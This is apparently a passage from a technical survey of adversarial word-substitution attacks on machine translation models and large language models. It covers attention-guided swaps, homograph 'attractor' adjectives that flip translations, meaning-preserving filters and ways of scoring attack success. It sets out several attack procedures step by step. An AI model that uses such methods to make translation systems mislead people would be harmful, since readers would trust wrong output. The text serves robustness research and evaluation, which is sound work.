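Sentence encoders are worse than counter-fitted word vectors at telling antonyms from synonyms. When Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per text, antonyms lowered the sentence similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower. Two sentences that share most of their words get similar vectors whatever the remaining words mean.

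This weakens the case for the last step of the Hybrid Attentive Attack. When the attack replaced one to five words in a set of Wikipedia sentences, their average similarity to the originals was 0.83 to 0.84. Chiang and Lee used different texts and a different version of the encoder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a score in this range is weak evidence that the meaning survived. The attack takes the highest-scoring candidate and sets no minimum score, so it returns a sentence even when every candidate is poor. Other forms of the same word scored highest in Chiang and Lee's test, so the rule probably favours swaps like "banks" for "bank" whenever RoBERTa proposes them.

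Perplexity comes closer to measuring naturalness. It expresses how improbable a language model finds a text of n tokens:

PPL(x) = [p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Sadrizadeh and colleagues use a language model to keep perplexity low in the attack that hides a sentence behind one inserted word. TransFool, an earlier attack by Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), uses a language model's word vectors in its search to keep the changed sentence fluent and close in meaning to the original.

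However, perplexity averages over the whole text, so it can hide a single bad word. Suppose an attack on a 20-token sentence swaps a token of probability 0.1 for one of probability 0.001, and the other probabilities stay the same. The sentence's probability falls to a hundredth of its original value, but its perplexity rises by only 26%, since 100^(1/20) is about 1.26. Either a grammatical error or a correct but rare word could cause that rise.

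Grammar checkers look for errors directly, but they miss many. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no mistakes, and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors. They had also noticed that an attack combining LanguageTool with strict similarity thresholds often produced ungrammatical sentences. This happened because the thresholds favoured other forms of the same verb and LanguageTool missed the resulting errors.

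Strict filters also leave the attacker with fewer swaps, because a high-attention word can't be replaced if no substitute passes the filter. TransRepair's dictionary includes a pair of words only if their similarity exceeds 0.9 in two sets of word vectors. Shao and colleagues allowed up to five changed sentences for each of 2,001 originals. When WALI chose the positions, TransRepair's rule produced 3,710 changed sentences, or 37% of the maximum, while CAT's rule produced 8,830, or 88%.

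Stricter filtering of replacements also makes attacks succeed less often. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two leading synonym-swap attacks and found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. They then asked people to judge the swaps and tightened the filters to match those judgments. The success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, which suggests that most of the earlier successes depended on swaps that a careful reader would reject.

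## What changes inside the model when a high-attention token is swapped?

A swap directly changes only one thing, the token's embedding, which is the vector the model looks up for a token before it takes any context into account. In a simplified model with a single attention layer, the change reaches the translation in five steps:

1. The new embedding gives the swapped position a new key and a new value.
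2. When the decoder is about to produce a target token, it multiplies its query with the new key, so the swapped position gets a new score.
3. Because the attention weights have to add up to 1, one new score changes all of them.
4. The weighted sum of the values therefore changes too. This sum, the context vector, carries the information from the source sentence into the current step.
5. The decoder computes new probabilities from the context vector and may pick a different target token.

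In the last step, the output word changes only if another word becomes more probable. Suppose "Ufer" has a probability of .70 and the runner-up .15. A swap could narrow this to .45 against .40 without changing the translation, while a slightly larger change would replace "Ufer" with the runner-up.

A changed target token becomes part of the target prefix, the translation the decoder has produced so far. The decoder computes its later queries from this prefix, so later attention weights change too. The size of the effect varies from word to word. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) examined a German-to-English Transformer in which "gentlemen" depended largely on the "ladies" before it, and "thanking" strongly influenced the choice of "for". Replacing "thanking" with another verb would probably change the preposition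 too. Such knock-on errors help explain Zeng and Xiong's finding that attacks near the front of a sentence do more damage. The amount of training data may also matter, since *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) found that models trained on more data tend to rely more on the source.

### Attention shift and content change

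Let aᵢ and vᵢ be the weight and value of source token i before the swap, and a′ᵢ and v′ᵢ the same quantities after it. The context vector is c = Σ aᵢvᵢ before the swap and c′ = Σ a′ᵢv′ᵢ after it. Adding and subtracting Σ a′ᵢvᵢ splits the difference into two parts:

c′ − c = Σ a′ᵢv′ᵢ − Σ aᵢvᵢ

= (Σ a′ᵢvᵢ − Σ aᵢvᵢ) + (Σ a′ᵢv′ᵢ − Σ a′ᵢvᵢ)

= Σ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) vᵢ + Σ a′ᵢ (v′ᵢ − vᵢ)

The left sum is the attention shift, the effect of changing the weights while keeping the old values, and the right sum is the content change, the effect of then changing the values under the new weights.

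In the one-layer model, swapping the token at position k changes only the value at that position, so the content change is a′ₖ(v′ₖ − vₖ). A swap at a heavily weighted position can have a large effect because the weight multiplies the difference between the new and old values. The translation can also change with almost no shift in attention, since the content change can be large even when the weights stay the same and the attention shift is zero.

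The weight in this formula is the one after the swap, whereas an attacker ranks tokens by their weights before it. (Adding and subtracting Σ aᵢv′ᵢ instead gives an equally valid split, with the old weights in the content change. How much of the difference counts as attention shift is therefore partly a matter of convention.)

Suppose the decoder is about to translate the last word of "They reached the bank", and swapping that word lowers its attention score from 3 to 2.

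| | They | reached | the | last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight before | .10 | .10 | .10 | .71 |
| Score after | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight after | .17 | .17 | .17 | .48 |

The first three words each gain about 80% in weight only because the last word loses weight. Their own scores do not change, so "reached" has a higher weight but is no more relevant than before.

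Suppose each value is a single number instead of a vector, with 1, 2 and 3 for the first three words and 10 for the last, which the swap changes to 6. The context value falls from 7.69 to 3.90. The attention shift accounts for 1.89 of this drop and the content change for 1.90. If the weights had stayed the same, the content change alone would have lowered the context value by 2.84. If the value of "reached" had dropped by 4 instead, again with fixed weights, the context value would have fallen by only 0.39.

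When a position's attention weight is close to 1, small changes in its score have little effect on the weight. The derivative of a softmax weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is about .21 at a weight of .71 but only about .01 at .99. Swapping a token that has nearly all the attention therefore affects the output mostly by changing the token's value vector, unless the score falls a lot.

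### Changing only the weights

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the effect of shifting attention alone. They kept the encoder's vectors fixed in a German-to-English LSTM translator and altered the attention weights for one target word at a time. They shuffled the weights, made them all equal, or removed the largest one. For 68% of function words (such as "the" and "of") and 21% of content words, at least one of these changes left the target word unchanged. In one example, the model still produced "accessible" after they moved its attention from "verfügbar" ("accessible") to "alle" ("everyone").

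They conclude that attention can't reliably explain a translation model's output, but their results for content words are fairly encouraging for an attacker. Only 15% of content words stayed the same when the largest attention weight was removed, while 83% did when the decoder attended only to the top-weighted position. That position usually supplied most of what the decoder needed. The test doesn't measure whether a change causes errors in later words, because each change applied to a single decoding step.

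Outside translation, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* that small, carefully chosen shifts in attention can be enough for an attack to succeed. They perturbed 1% of the attention in pre-trained language models without changing the words, with a success rate of up to 98%. An attacker who swaps words has much less control over attention, since the new word determines all the new weights at once.

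### Changing the output while the weights stay put

An attack by Hsieh and colleagues replaced "enjoyed" with "jammed" in "I truly enjoyed my visit here". BERT's classification of the review flipped from positive to negative, but the attention score at that position rose only from .126 to .133, and no other score moved by more than .01. In an LSTM classifier, replacing "my" with "cello" also flipped the result, and the attention score of the unchanged word "enjoyed" fell from .528 to .309. These are single examples from classifiers, but a shift in attention doesn't easily explain the BERT result.

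The German noun "Schlange" can mean a snake or a queue, and only the context determines which. In *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) found that when a German-to-English Transformer translated such ambiguous nouns, its average attention weight on the noun itself was .74, compared with .69 for nouns in general. They had expected the decoder to attend more to the context, and concluded that the encoder had already put the necessary context into the noun's vector.

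A later experiment supports this. In *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) trained a classifier to predict from a noun's vector whether the model had translated the noun correctly. The classifier did much better with the encoder's vectors than with the embeddings.

An attacker could therefore change the translation of "Schlange" from "queue" to "snake" by replacing a context word, while the decoder's attention stays on "Schlange". The value vector of "Schlange" would change even though the token didn't. A rule that uses cross-attention to choose which words to attack would rank "Schlange" high and might miss the context word that determines its translation.

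### When a high weight carries little

A token's contribution to the context vector depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the length of the weighted vector. In the paper's German-to-English Transformer, the end-of-sentence marker tended to get high weights, but its vector was so short that it added little.

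Ferrando and Costa-jussà explain high attention to the end marker or the final full stop as a way of keeping out source information. The decoder adds the attention output to its own vector through a residual connection, which carries that vector past the attention layer unchanged. If most of the attention weight falls on a nearly empty vector, little source information gets through and the target prefix largely determines the next word. In their test data, these tokens received more than half of the attention for 49% of adpositions (such as "of" and "for"), 24% of nouns and 12% of verbs. Swapping a source token probably has less effect on those words.

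In one of five training runs, the near-zero value vector belonged instead to the final full stop, which an attacker can replace. A ranking by attention weight alone could therefore select a punctuation mark. Replacing a token that has a short value vector can still affect the output substantially, because v′ₖ − vₖ can be large if the replacement's value vector is long. But few replacements for a full stop leave the sentence looking natural.

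This is a particular problem for WALI, which matches each target token to the source word with the largest attention weight. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched words this way, the alignment error rate was 47.7% even in the best decoder layer. Using the length of the weighted vector instead lowered it to 41.4%, while fast_align, a standard word-alignment program, had an error rate of 28.4%. Ferrando and Costa-jussà lowered the rate to 39.3% by ignoring the end marker and the final full stop.

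### What the one-layer picture leaves out

The base Transformer passes the source through six encoder layers before the decoder attends to it. Self-attention mixes the token vectors in every layer, so swapping one token changes all of them from the first layer on. The content change therefore has a term for every source token, not just the swapped one, and any attention score can change because all the keys have changed.

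In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) measured a token's influence on the other tokens by blocking their attention to it in one layer and checking how much their vectors changed. Rare tokens had more influence than frequent ones, and in the first layer of a translation encoder their influence was extreme. The extreme effect disappeared when the researchers randomly replaced 10% of the input tokens during training, which suggests that it came from overfitting. The experiment blocked attention to tokens instead of swapping them, but the result suggests that a rare replacement may disturb its neighbours more than a common one.

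Self-attention weights may be a poor guide to how a swap affects other tokens. Ferrando and Costa-jussà cite earlier work in which fixed patterns replaced the encoder's learned attention weights without hurting the translation. When the weights are fixed, a swap can't change them, but the new word still affects neighbouring tokens through its value vector.

Heads complicate the picture further. Each head transforms the values with its own matrices before the model adds up the results:

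c = Σₕ Σᵢ aᵢʰ fʰ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the encoder's vector for source token i, aᵢʰ is its weight in head h, and fʰ is that head's transformation. If two heads each give a token a weight of 0.5 but map its vector to opposite directions, their contributions can cancel out even though the average weight is still 0.5.

Different decoder layers also attend to different source words at the same step. In an example from Kobayashi and colleagues, the decoder had just produced "a" and was about to produce "student". Its early layers attended mainly to "ein", the source of "a", and its later layers to "Schüler", the source of "student". An attacker who uses the weights from an early layer may therefore find the source of the previous target word rather than the next one.

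### Many swaps, same translation

The opposite failure also occurs: an attacker replaces several source words and the translation doesn't change. Chaturvedi, KP and Garain (2019), in *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs*, searched for such cases in 500 sentences from TED talks. Their method works in three steps:

1. Compute how sensitive the original translation's probability is to each source embedding, and start with the least sensitive position.
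2. Put a mixture of all candidate words at that position, with equal shares at first. Adjust the shares by gradient descent to make the original translation as probable as possible, then pick the word with the largest share.
3. Keep the replacement if it passes a test on the translation's probability, and move on to the next position. Go through the sentence up to five times.

The "soft attention" in the second step is a probability distribution over candidate words for one position, and is unrelated to the victim model's attention weights. The method is a white-box attack that uses gradients, but it does not use information about which source words the model attends to.

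An attack succeeded if the model gave exactly the same translation for the original and the changed sentence.

| Victim model | Languages | Success rate | Average share of tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | English to German | 61.6% | 41% |
| Transformer | English to French | 64.8% | 36% |
| LSTM with attention | English to German | 67.8% | 58% |
| LSTM with attention | English to French | 70.8% | 61% |

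The changed sentences are mostly nonsense. The Transformer translated both "Is it something about the light?" and "Is Bald passage about the light?" as "Geht es um das Licht?", which is a fair translation of the first. Not every successful attack reveals a model error, since two different source words can have the same correct translation, but that hardly explains cases like this one.

The choice of replacement mattered more than the choice of position. Picking positions at random lowered the success rates by only 6 to 11 percentage points. When the attack kept the original positions but took replacements from HotFlip, an older method that uses gradients to estimate the best swap, success rates were 32% to 45% and far fewer tokens were replaced. The successful replacements either barely changed the context vectors or changed them in ways that didn't affect which target tokens ranked highest.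 The researchers didn't measure attention or context vectors, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They also saw no clear pattern in the kinds of words replaced, which included both function words and words central to the topic.

The effect was specific to the model under attack. The English-to-German Transformer's translations of the original and changed sentences had a BLEU score of 88.6 against each other. When Chaturvedi and colleagues gave the same sentence pairs to the English-to-German LSTM, the score was only 20.6.

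## What does replacing "bank" with "shore" show?

The effect of replacing "bank" with "shore" depends on the sentence, the target language and how the model originally translated "bank". A changed translation can be an error, a harmless variant or an improvement. The table shows five possible outcomes. Its translations are invented, but they use ordinary dictionary equivalents.

| English sentence | Translation with "bank" | Translation with "shore" | Result |
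|---|---|---|---|
| They sat on the … and watched the river | Sie saßen am Ufer und beobachteten den Fluss | Sie saßen am Ufer und beobachteten den Fluss | no change |
| They sat on the … and watched the river | Ils étaient assis sur la rive et regardaient le fleuve | Ils étaient assis sur le rivage et regardaient le fleuve | harmless change |
| They sat on the … and watched the river | Sie saßen auf der Bank und beobachteten den Fluss | Sie saßen am Ufer und beobachteten den Fluss | error repaired |
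| The … raised its interest rates | Die Bank erhöhte ihre Zinsen | Das Ufer erhöhte seine Zinsen | correct translation of a different sentence |
| They sat on the … and watched the river | Sie saßen am Ufer und beobachteten den Fluss | Sie saßen am Ufer und bewachten den Fluss | new error |

German uses "Ufer" for both the bank of a river and the shore of a lake or sea, according to Langenscheidt's *German-English translation for "Ufer"*. A correct German translation of the river sentence may therefore stay exactly the same after the swap, however much attention "bank" received. In the experiments of Chaturvedi and colleagues, an unchanged translation usually meant that the model had missed a change in the source, but here it would be correct.

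In French, "rive" means the bank of a river, and "rivage" usually means the shore of a sea or lake. The article changes with the noun, from "la" to "le". The new French sentence has a BLEU score of only about 53 out of 100 when measured against the old translation, although the model has made no mistake.

Suppose instead that the model had wrongly translated "bank" as "Bank". Vocably's open online dictionary entry, *bank in german*, lists two meanings for "die Bank", a bench and a credit institution. German readers would take "Sie saßen auf der Bank" to mean that the people sat on a bench, which is plausible beside a river, so few would suspect an error. Replacing "bank" with "shore" corrects the translation, but an attacker who checks only whether the output changed would count the correction as a successful attack. A developer could also learn from the swap, but the bug is in the translation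 of the original sentence.

In a sentence about money, "shore" isn't a synonym for "bank". "The shore raised its interest rates" is nonsense, and so is a faithful German translation. Three of the five words in that translation differ from the translation of the original sentence, because the noun changes and the article and possessive must match its gender.

A model might also mistranslate "shore" in such a sentence because the word doesn't fit there. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) placed 150 Mandarin nouns in sentences that suited them and in sentences meant for other kinds of things, such as an occupation in a sentence about fruit. Nine language models gave the usual English translation in 86% of the suitable sentences and 71% of the unsuitable ones. The drop shows a weakness, but an attacker would have trouble exploiting it unnoticed because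 readers of the source would see that the sentence makes no sense.

### When the swap counts as an attack

Three conditions must hold for the swap to count as a successful attack:

1. The model translated the original sentence correctly.
2. The new source sentence reads naturally and means the same as the old one in its context.
3. The new translation is wrong for the new source sentence.

Only the last row of the table meets all three conditions. "Bewachten" means "guarded", so the model has mistranslated "watched", a word the attacker didn't change. A wrong translation of "shore" itself would also count. The repaired translation fails the first condition, the money sentence fails the second, and the unchanged German and the harmless French variant fail the third.

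It is unclear whether the first condition holds when the source is ambiguous. "They met at the bank" could refer to a river or a financial institution, so "Ufer" and "Bank" are both defensible translations. Replacing "bank" with "shore" removes the ambiguity, so a change from "Bank" to "Ufer" doesn't show that either translation was wrong.

Sometimes a good translation should keep the ambiguity. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of examples that strong translation models mistranslate, includes a Latin prophecy that can mean a soldier will return safely or die in war, depending on where the reader attaches the word "never". Most models' German translations kept only the safe return.

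### Why ambiguous words are attractive targets

Replacing "bank" with "shore" usually makes translation easier, because "shore" has fewer common meanings. The reverse swap is more promising for an attacker. In "They sat on the shore and watched the river", "bank" is a natural replacement, but a model translating into German must then choose between "Ufer" and "Bank". *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (2026) gives a similar example in Spanish, where "bank" is "banco" for the financial institution and "orilla" for the riverbank.

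As with "Schlange", the right choice depends on the rest of the sentence, so an attacker can leave the ambiguous word alone and change its context. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) gives the example "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988". Google Translate rendered "spring" as "Quelle", a source of water. Without "hot", it correctly translated "spring" as the season.

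Emelin and colleagues attribute this to translation models relying too much on which words occurred together in the training data. "Hot" often appears with "spring" meaning a water source, so it makes the model more likely to choose "Quelle", even when the year makes the meaning obvious. They call such a context word an "attractor".

### Tipping the meaning with one adjective

Emelin and colleagues turned this idea into an attack on English-to-German models. They used about 100 English homographs, words with one spelling and several unrelated meanings, and "bank" was among them. All were nouns that German translates with different nouns depending on the meaning. The attack works as follows:

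1. Find the homographs in the training data and use their German translations to sort the sentences by meaning.
2. For each context word w and each meaning s, count the sentences in which they occur together, count(w, s).
3. Compute the pull of w towards a wrong meaning, count(w, wrong meaning) − count(w, right meaning).
4. Insert an adjective with a strong pull before a noun, or put it in place of an existing adjective.
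5. Translate the new sentence. The attack succeeds if the model had translated the homograph correctly before and now gives it the meaning that the adjective favours.

As an invented example, suppose "private" occurs in 900 training sentences about financial banks and 20 about riverbanks. Its pull towards the financial meaning is the difference, 880. An attacker could then insert "private" before "bank" in "They fished from the bank all afternoon and caught nothing".

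Several filters keep the sentences natural and the meaning clear. The adjective must appear in the training data describing the noun in its intended meaning, which should exclude a "flying bat" from a sentence about baseball. The new sentence's perplexity can be at most 20% higher than the original's. A German masked language model must also predict the homograph's correct meaning from the rest of the reference translation, which removes sentences with too little context.

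Before editing anything, the researchers checked whether the counts predicted ordinary translation errors. They averaged the pull over all the words in a sentence and selected the 3,000 sentences that leaned most strongly towards a wrong meaning. Models made up to 6.1 times as many errors on the homographs in these sentences as on those in randomly chosen ones. The Transformer's accuracy was 77% to 82%, compared with up to 96% on the random sentences. Part of the effect comes from rare meanings, since 64% to 73% of the selected sentences also appeared in a set the researchers built by choosing each homograph's rarest meaning.

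The attack targeted a Transformer, an LSTM and a convolutional model, each trained once on film subtitles and once on news and similar text. For each type of text, it used 10,000 edited sentences with the adjectives most strongly associated with the wrong sense of the homograph. Success rates ranged from 4.62% to 24.39%, up to 4.25 times the rate for randomly selected edits. Edits next to the homograph worked better than edits elsewhere, and the models trained on subtitles were easier to mislead.

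Three of the successful edits show how ordinary the adjectives can be:

| Edit | German noun before | German noun after |
|---|---|---|
| opens the **large** boot | Kofferraum (boot of a car) | Stiefel (footwear) |
| raise **new** capital | Kapital (money) | Hauptstadt (capital city) |
| keep the **small** change | Rest (the remainder) | Veränderung (alteration) |

These success rates are lower than those of many other attacks, but success requires the model to make one particular kind of mistake on one particular word, which is a much stricter criterion than a drop in BLEU. The edits add information, so they don't fully preserve meaning, but describing a car boot as "large" doesn't change the sense of "boot" to footwear.

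The edits didn't confuse people in the same way. Two bilingual judges chose the wrong meaning in 11.23% of the edited sentences and 11.45% of the unedited ones. They rated the edited sentences slightly less natural, at 3.94 out of 5 against 4.18, although they agreed poorly on these ratings.

Models trained on the same data were mostly fooled by different edits. For any two types of model, only 6% to 18% of the edits that fooled either one fooled both. Two Transformers that differed only in their random starting weights shared 25% of their failures on subtitles and 12% on news. A surrogate may therefore be a poor guide to which ambiguous words an attacker can make the victim mistranslate. The method of Emelin and colleagues doesn't need a surrogate to choose its edits, but it needs text similar to the victim's training data.

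### Where attention goes

Attention weights played no part in choosing these adjectives, and cross-attention might not have found them. In the German-to-English Transformer that Tang and colleagues studied in 2018, the average weight of .74 on ambiguous nouns was well above the .57 for words in general. In an LSTM, the average was .63 for ambiguous nouns and .48 for words in general. (These figures use the largest weight from any head, so they aren't comparable with averages over heads.)

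An attacker who selects the ambiguous nouns with the highest attention weights may also be selecting the ones that the model translates most reliably. Accuracy rose with the weight on the noun, and many nouns with weights below .3 had no translation in the output. This correlation comes from unedited sentences, so it doesn't show how easily a swap would damage the translation. It suggests, though, that a high weight is a poor sign that the model is uncertain about a noun's meaning.

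Later decoder layers may be more useful for finding the relevant context. In the eight-layer Transformer, attention to the ambiguous noun peaked in the fifth layer and then fell. One test sentence contained "Stelle", which can mean a job or a place. When the model produced "job", its eighth layer also attended to "garantiert" ("guaranteed") and "Leuten" ("people"), which received little attention in the fifth layer.

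In their 2019 experiments, Tang and colleagues found that 87% of ambiguous German nouns had their largest self-attention weight on themselves in the encoder's first layer when the target language was English. From the second layer on, much more of the weight was on context words. Ambiguous nouns also had more weight on context words than nouns in general did, and their attention was concentrated on fewer words.

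An attacker could therefore look at the row for "bank" in the encoder's self-attention grid and replace the context word that has the largest weight. The Hybrid Attentive Attack sums each column instead, so a word that matters only for the meaning of "bank" could rank low. Even if the attacker uses the row, replacing the word with the largest weight might not change the translation.

### How well large language models translate ambiguous words

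Large language models handle ambiguous words better than many dedicated translation models, but still make mistakes. *DIBIMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 systems on 667 English sentences, each with an ambiguous noun or verb. Human annotators checked lists of good and bad translations for each word in eight target languages. The table gives the percentage of good translations among those that matched either list.

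| System | Average over languages | German |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, a small open language model | 69.8 | 74.7 |
| DeepL | 65.7 | 81.9 |
| Google Translate | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| OPUS, small Transformers for single language pairs | 36.0 | 34.9 |

(The OPUS average covers seven languages.)

These percentages are much lower than the 96% that Emelin and colleagues measured on random sentences, partly because the benchmark contains many rare meanings, such as a "shot" of whiskey. On average, accuracy was 34.5 points lower for meanings ranked ninth or below in frequency than for a word's most common meaning. When systems chose a wrong meaning, they chose one more common than the right one about three-quarters of the time. An attacker may therefore do best with a word that the source uses in an unusual sense.

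The scores exclude translations that matched neither list, which made up about a quarter of GPT-4's output. Martelli and colleagues collected the GPT-4 translations in November 2023, so today's best models may do considerably better.

Newer language models are good at identifying a word's meaning when asked directly. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 matched systems designed for that task, and that language models could explain a word's meaning in context with up to 98% accuracy. This doesn't guarantee a correct translation. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) reviews recent work and concludes that models still often misclassify less common meanings and remain biased towards particular meanings when translating.

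Small models can have much more trouble. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 8,355 uses of 324 ambiguous Chinese words. The model assigned the highest probability to a correct English translation in 45.5% of cases. Aligning its Chinese and English word vectors raised this to 53.7%. The test reduced each meaning to a single English word, so it is a narrower test than translating whole sentences.

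Word order may give adjectives extra influence in many of these models. Most large language models process text from left to right, so the vector for a word draws only on that word and the ones before it. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) includes the test sentences "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". A left-to-right model can use "steep" or "local" to compute the vector for "bank", but not "water" or "money". The later words can still affect the translation, because the model processes the whole source sentence before it starts to translate.

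Small changes outside the source sentence can also affect the translation. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues gave the nine models, including GPT-5.5, false definitions of familiar words, for example that the Mandarin word for "programmer" means "apple". The models used the false meaning in 64% of translations when the sentence supported the usual meaning and in 86% when it supported the false one. Changing "means" to "may mean" in the definition lowered the overall rate from 75% to 57%. It also made the models more sensitive to context, as the gap between the two kinds of sentence grew from 22 to 36 percentage points. Because the definitions were invented, these experiments don't measure how often the models confuse two established meanings of a word like "bank".

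## When does a changed translation count as a successful attack?

Researchers can't easily read every translation when they attack a thousand sentences, so most papers judge success by an automatic score, usually the fall in BLEU against a human reference. But the reference is a translation of the original sentence, and replacing a word may change the correct translation. BLEU can therefore fall because the model translated the new word correctly.

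Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case, the Chinese sentence in which "high-level leadership" replaced "high and new technologies". The model translated the changed sentence faithfully into English, except that it left out America, as it had before the swap. The translation's BLEU score against the old reference is 2.86, down from 39.20.

Scoring against the old reference can also miss a real error. When "win" was swapped for "lost" in the Biden sentence, Google's translation did not change, so it would keep its old score even though it was now wrong.

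### Weighing the damage on both sides

Michel and colleagues compare the damage to the translation with the damage to the source. Let x and x′ be the source before and after the swap, y and y′ their translations, r the reference, and s a similarity score between 0 and 1. The relative loss of translation quality is:

d = [s(r, y) − s(r, y′)] / s(r, y), or 0 if the score doesn't fall

The attack succeeds if s(x, x′) + d > 1, meaning that the fraction of quality the translation loses, d, is larger than the similarity lost by changing the source, 1 − s(x, x′).

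If a swap lowers a translation's score from .60 to .42, the relative loss is .18/.60 = .30. With a source similarity of .85, the loss and similarity add up to 1.15 and the attack succeeds, but with a similarity of .65 they add up to .95 and it fails.

The loss is relative because language pairs that are easier to translate have more points to lose. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both source similarity and loss, and using their sum only when a single figure is necessary. This is sensible because a source similarity of .99 and a loss of .02 add up to 1.01, which counts as a success even though the translation has barely changed.

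However, the criterion still relies on the old reference. In the "high-level leadership" example, the two source sentences have a BLEU score of .61 against each other, and the relative loss is .93. The sum is 1.54, so the attack counts as a clear success even though the model made no new mistake.

*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) divides the relative loss by the damage to the source, d / (1 − s), instead of adding d and s. If both measures use the same similarity scores, the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the sum does. The two attacks above get .30/.15 = 2.0 and .30/.35 = 0.86. But the ratio favours tiny edits, since the attack with a similarity of .99 and a loss of .02 also gets 2.0.

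### Word swaps on LSTMs and Transformers

Michel and colleagues used their criterion to compare attacks on models that translate Czech, German and French into English. Each attack replaced up to three words per sentence. The neighbour swaps replaced a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in the model's vector space, and the letter swaps misspelled the word. The similarity score was chrF, which compares short sequences of characters instead of words. The ranges in the table cover the three source languages, and the sums come from the published averages.

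| Victim model | Loss, neighbour swaps | Source similarity, neighbour swaps | Sum, neighbour swaps | Sum, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, whole words | .15–.16 | .78 | .93–.94 | 1.07–1.10 |
| Transformer, whole words | .19–.21 | .75–.78 | .96–.98 | 1.06–1.09 |
| LSTM, word pieces | .15–.17 | .76–.78 | .91–.95 | 1.04–1.08 |
| Transformer, word pieces | .19 | .73–.77 | .92–.95 | 1.03–1.06 |

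Neighbour swaps hurt the Transformers more than the LSTMs, especially among the models that read whole words. Michel and colleagues don't explain why. On average, though, the swaps failed the test on every model, because they damaged the source more than the translation. In one French sentence, the attack replaced "pourquoi" ("why") with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which left the question meaningless.

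The comparison isn't entirely fair to word swaps. chrF hardly penalizes a misspelled word, which keeps most of its letters, but it penalizes replacing "bank" with "shore" more because the two words share no letters. Michel and colleagues also tried METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems. By that measure, neighbour swaps preserved the Czech and German sources better than letter swaps did, but not the French ones.

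### Drop ratios and cutoffs

The Hybrid Attentive Attack uses two drop ratios to measure damage to the translation. The first, the BLEU drop ratio, is:

BDR = [BLEU(r, y) − BLEU(r, y′)] / BLEU(r, y)

The second, UDR, replaces BLEU with similarity under the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). A fall from .60 to .42 again gives a drop ratio of .30. Unlike d, the ratio can be negative if the swap brings the translation closer to the reference. Two more scores, S-BLEU and S-USE, compare the old and new source sentences. The paper reports these source scores next to the drop ratios but doesn't combine the two.

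Michel and colleagues suggest adding the source similarity to the relative drop in translation score and counting a sum above 1 as a success. The result then depends on the metric. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, the attack on Google had an average BDR of .472 and S-BLEU of .364, so it failed with a sum of .836. With a UDR of .227 and S-USE of .840, it succeeded with a sum of 1.067. BLEU gives the changed source a low similarity score because replacing one word breaks every word sequence that contains it, while sentence encoders tend to give high scores, as Chiang and Lee found.

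Some papers use a fixed cutoff instead. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if BLEU falls by more than half. The attack succeeded on over 60% of 1,000 news sentences in every setting, with an average source similarity above .85. At its usual setting, more than 90% of the changed sentences lost over 30% of their BLEU score. The choice of cutoff can therefore greatly change the success rate of the same attack.

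*Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "consistency" score, which needs no reference translation and measures the similarity between the translations before and after the change. In the paper's tests, the score correlated with the share of BLEU that a model kept at .91 to .98 within each language pair. But those tests used misspellings and changes of letter case, which should not change the translation. A word swap often should, so consistency would penalize the correct change from "rive" to "rivage" and reward Google's unchanged translation of the Biden sentence.

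### Translating back into the source language

Zhang and colleagues avoid the old reference by comparing each source sentence with its own round trip. A second model, the backward model, translates the victim's output back into the source language. Let x̂ and x̂′ be the sentences that come back from x and x′. The effect of the attack is:

E(x, x′) = S(x, x̂) − S(x′, x̂′)

Here, S is BLEU. If the original scores 60 after the round trip and the changed sentence scores 24, the decrease is 36 points, or 60%. The reasoning is that a mistranslated sentence shouldn't come back intact. In the Biden example, the Chinese would be translated back as "won" while the changed source has "lost", so the test would detect the error. The definition also requires the victim to translate the original well and the original to survive its own round trip, which excludes sentences the victim already mistranslated.

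They built a black-box attack around this measure, called Word Saliency speedup Local Search (WSLS):

1. Collect the ten nearest neighbours of each word that pass a grammatical check by a parser.
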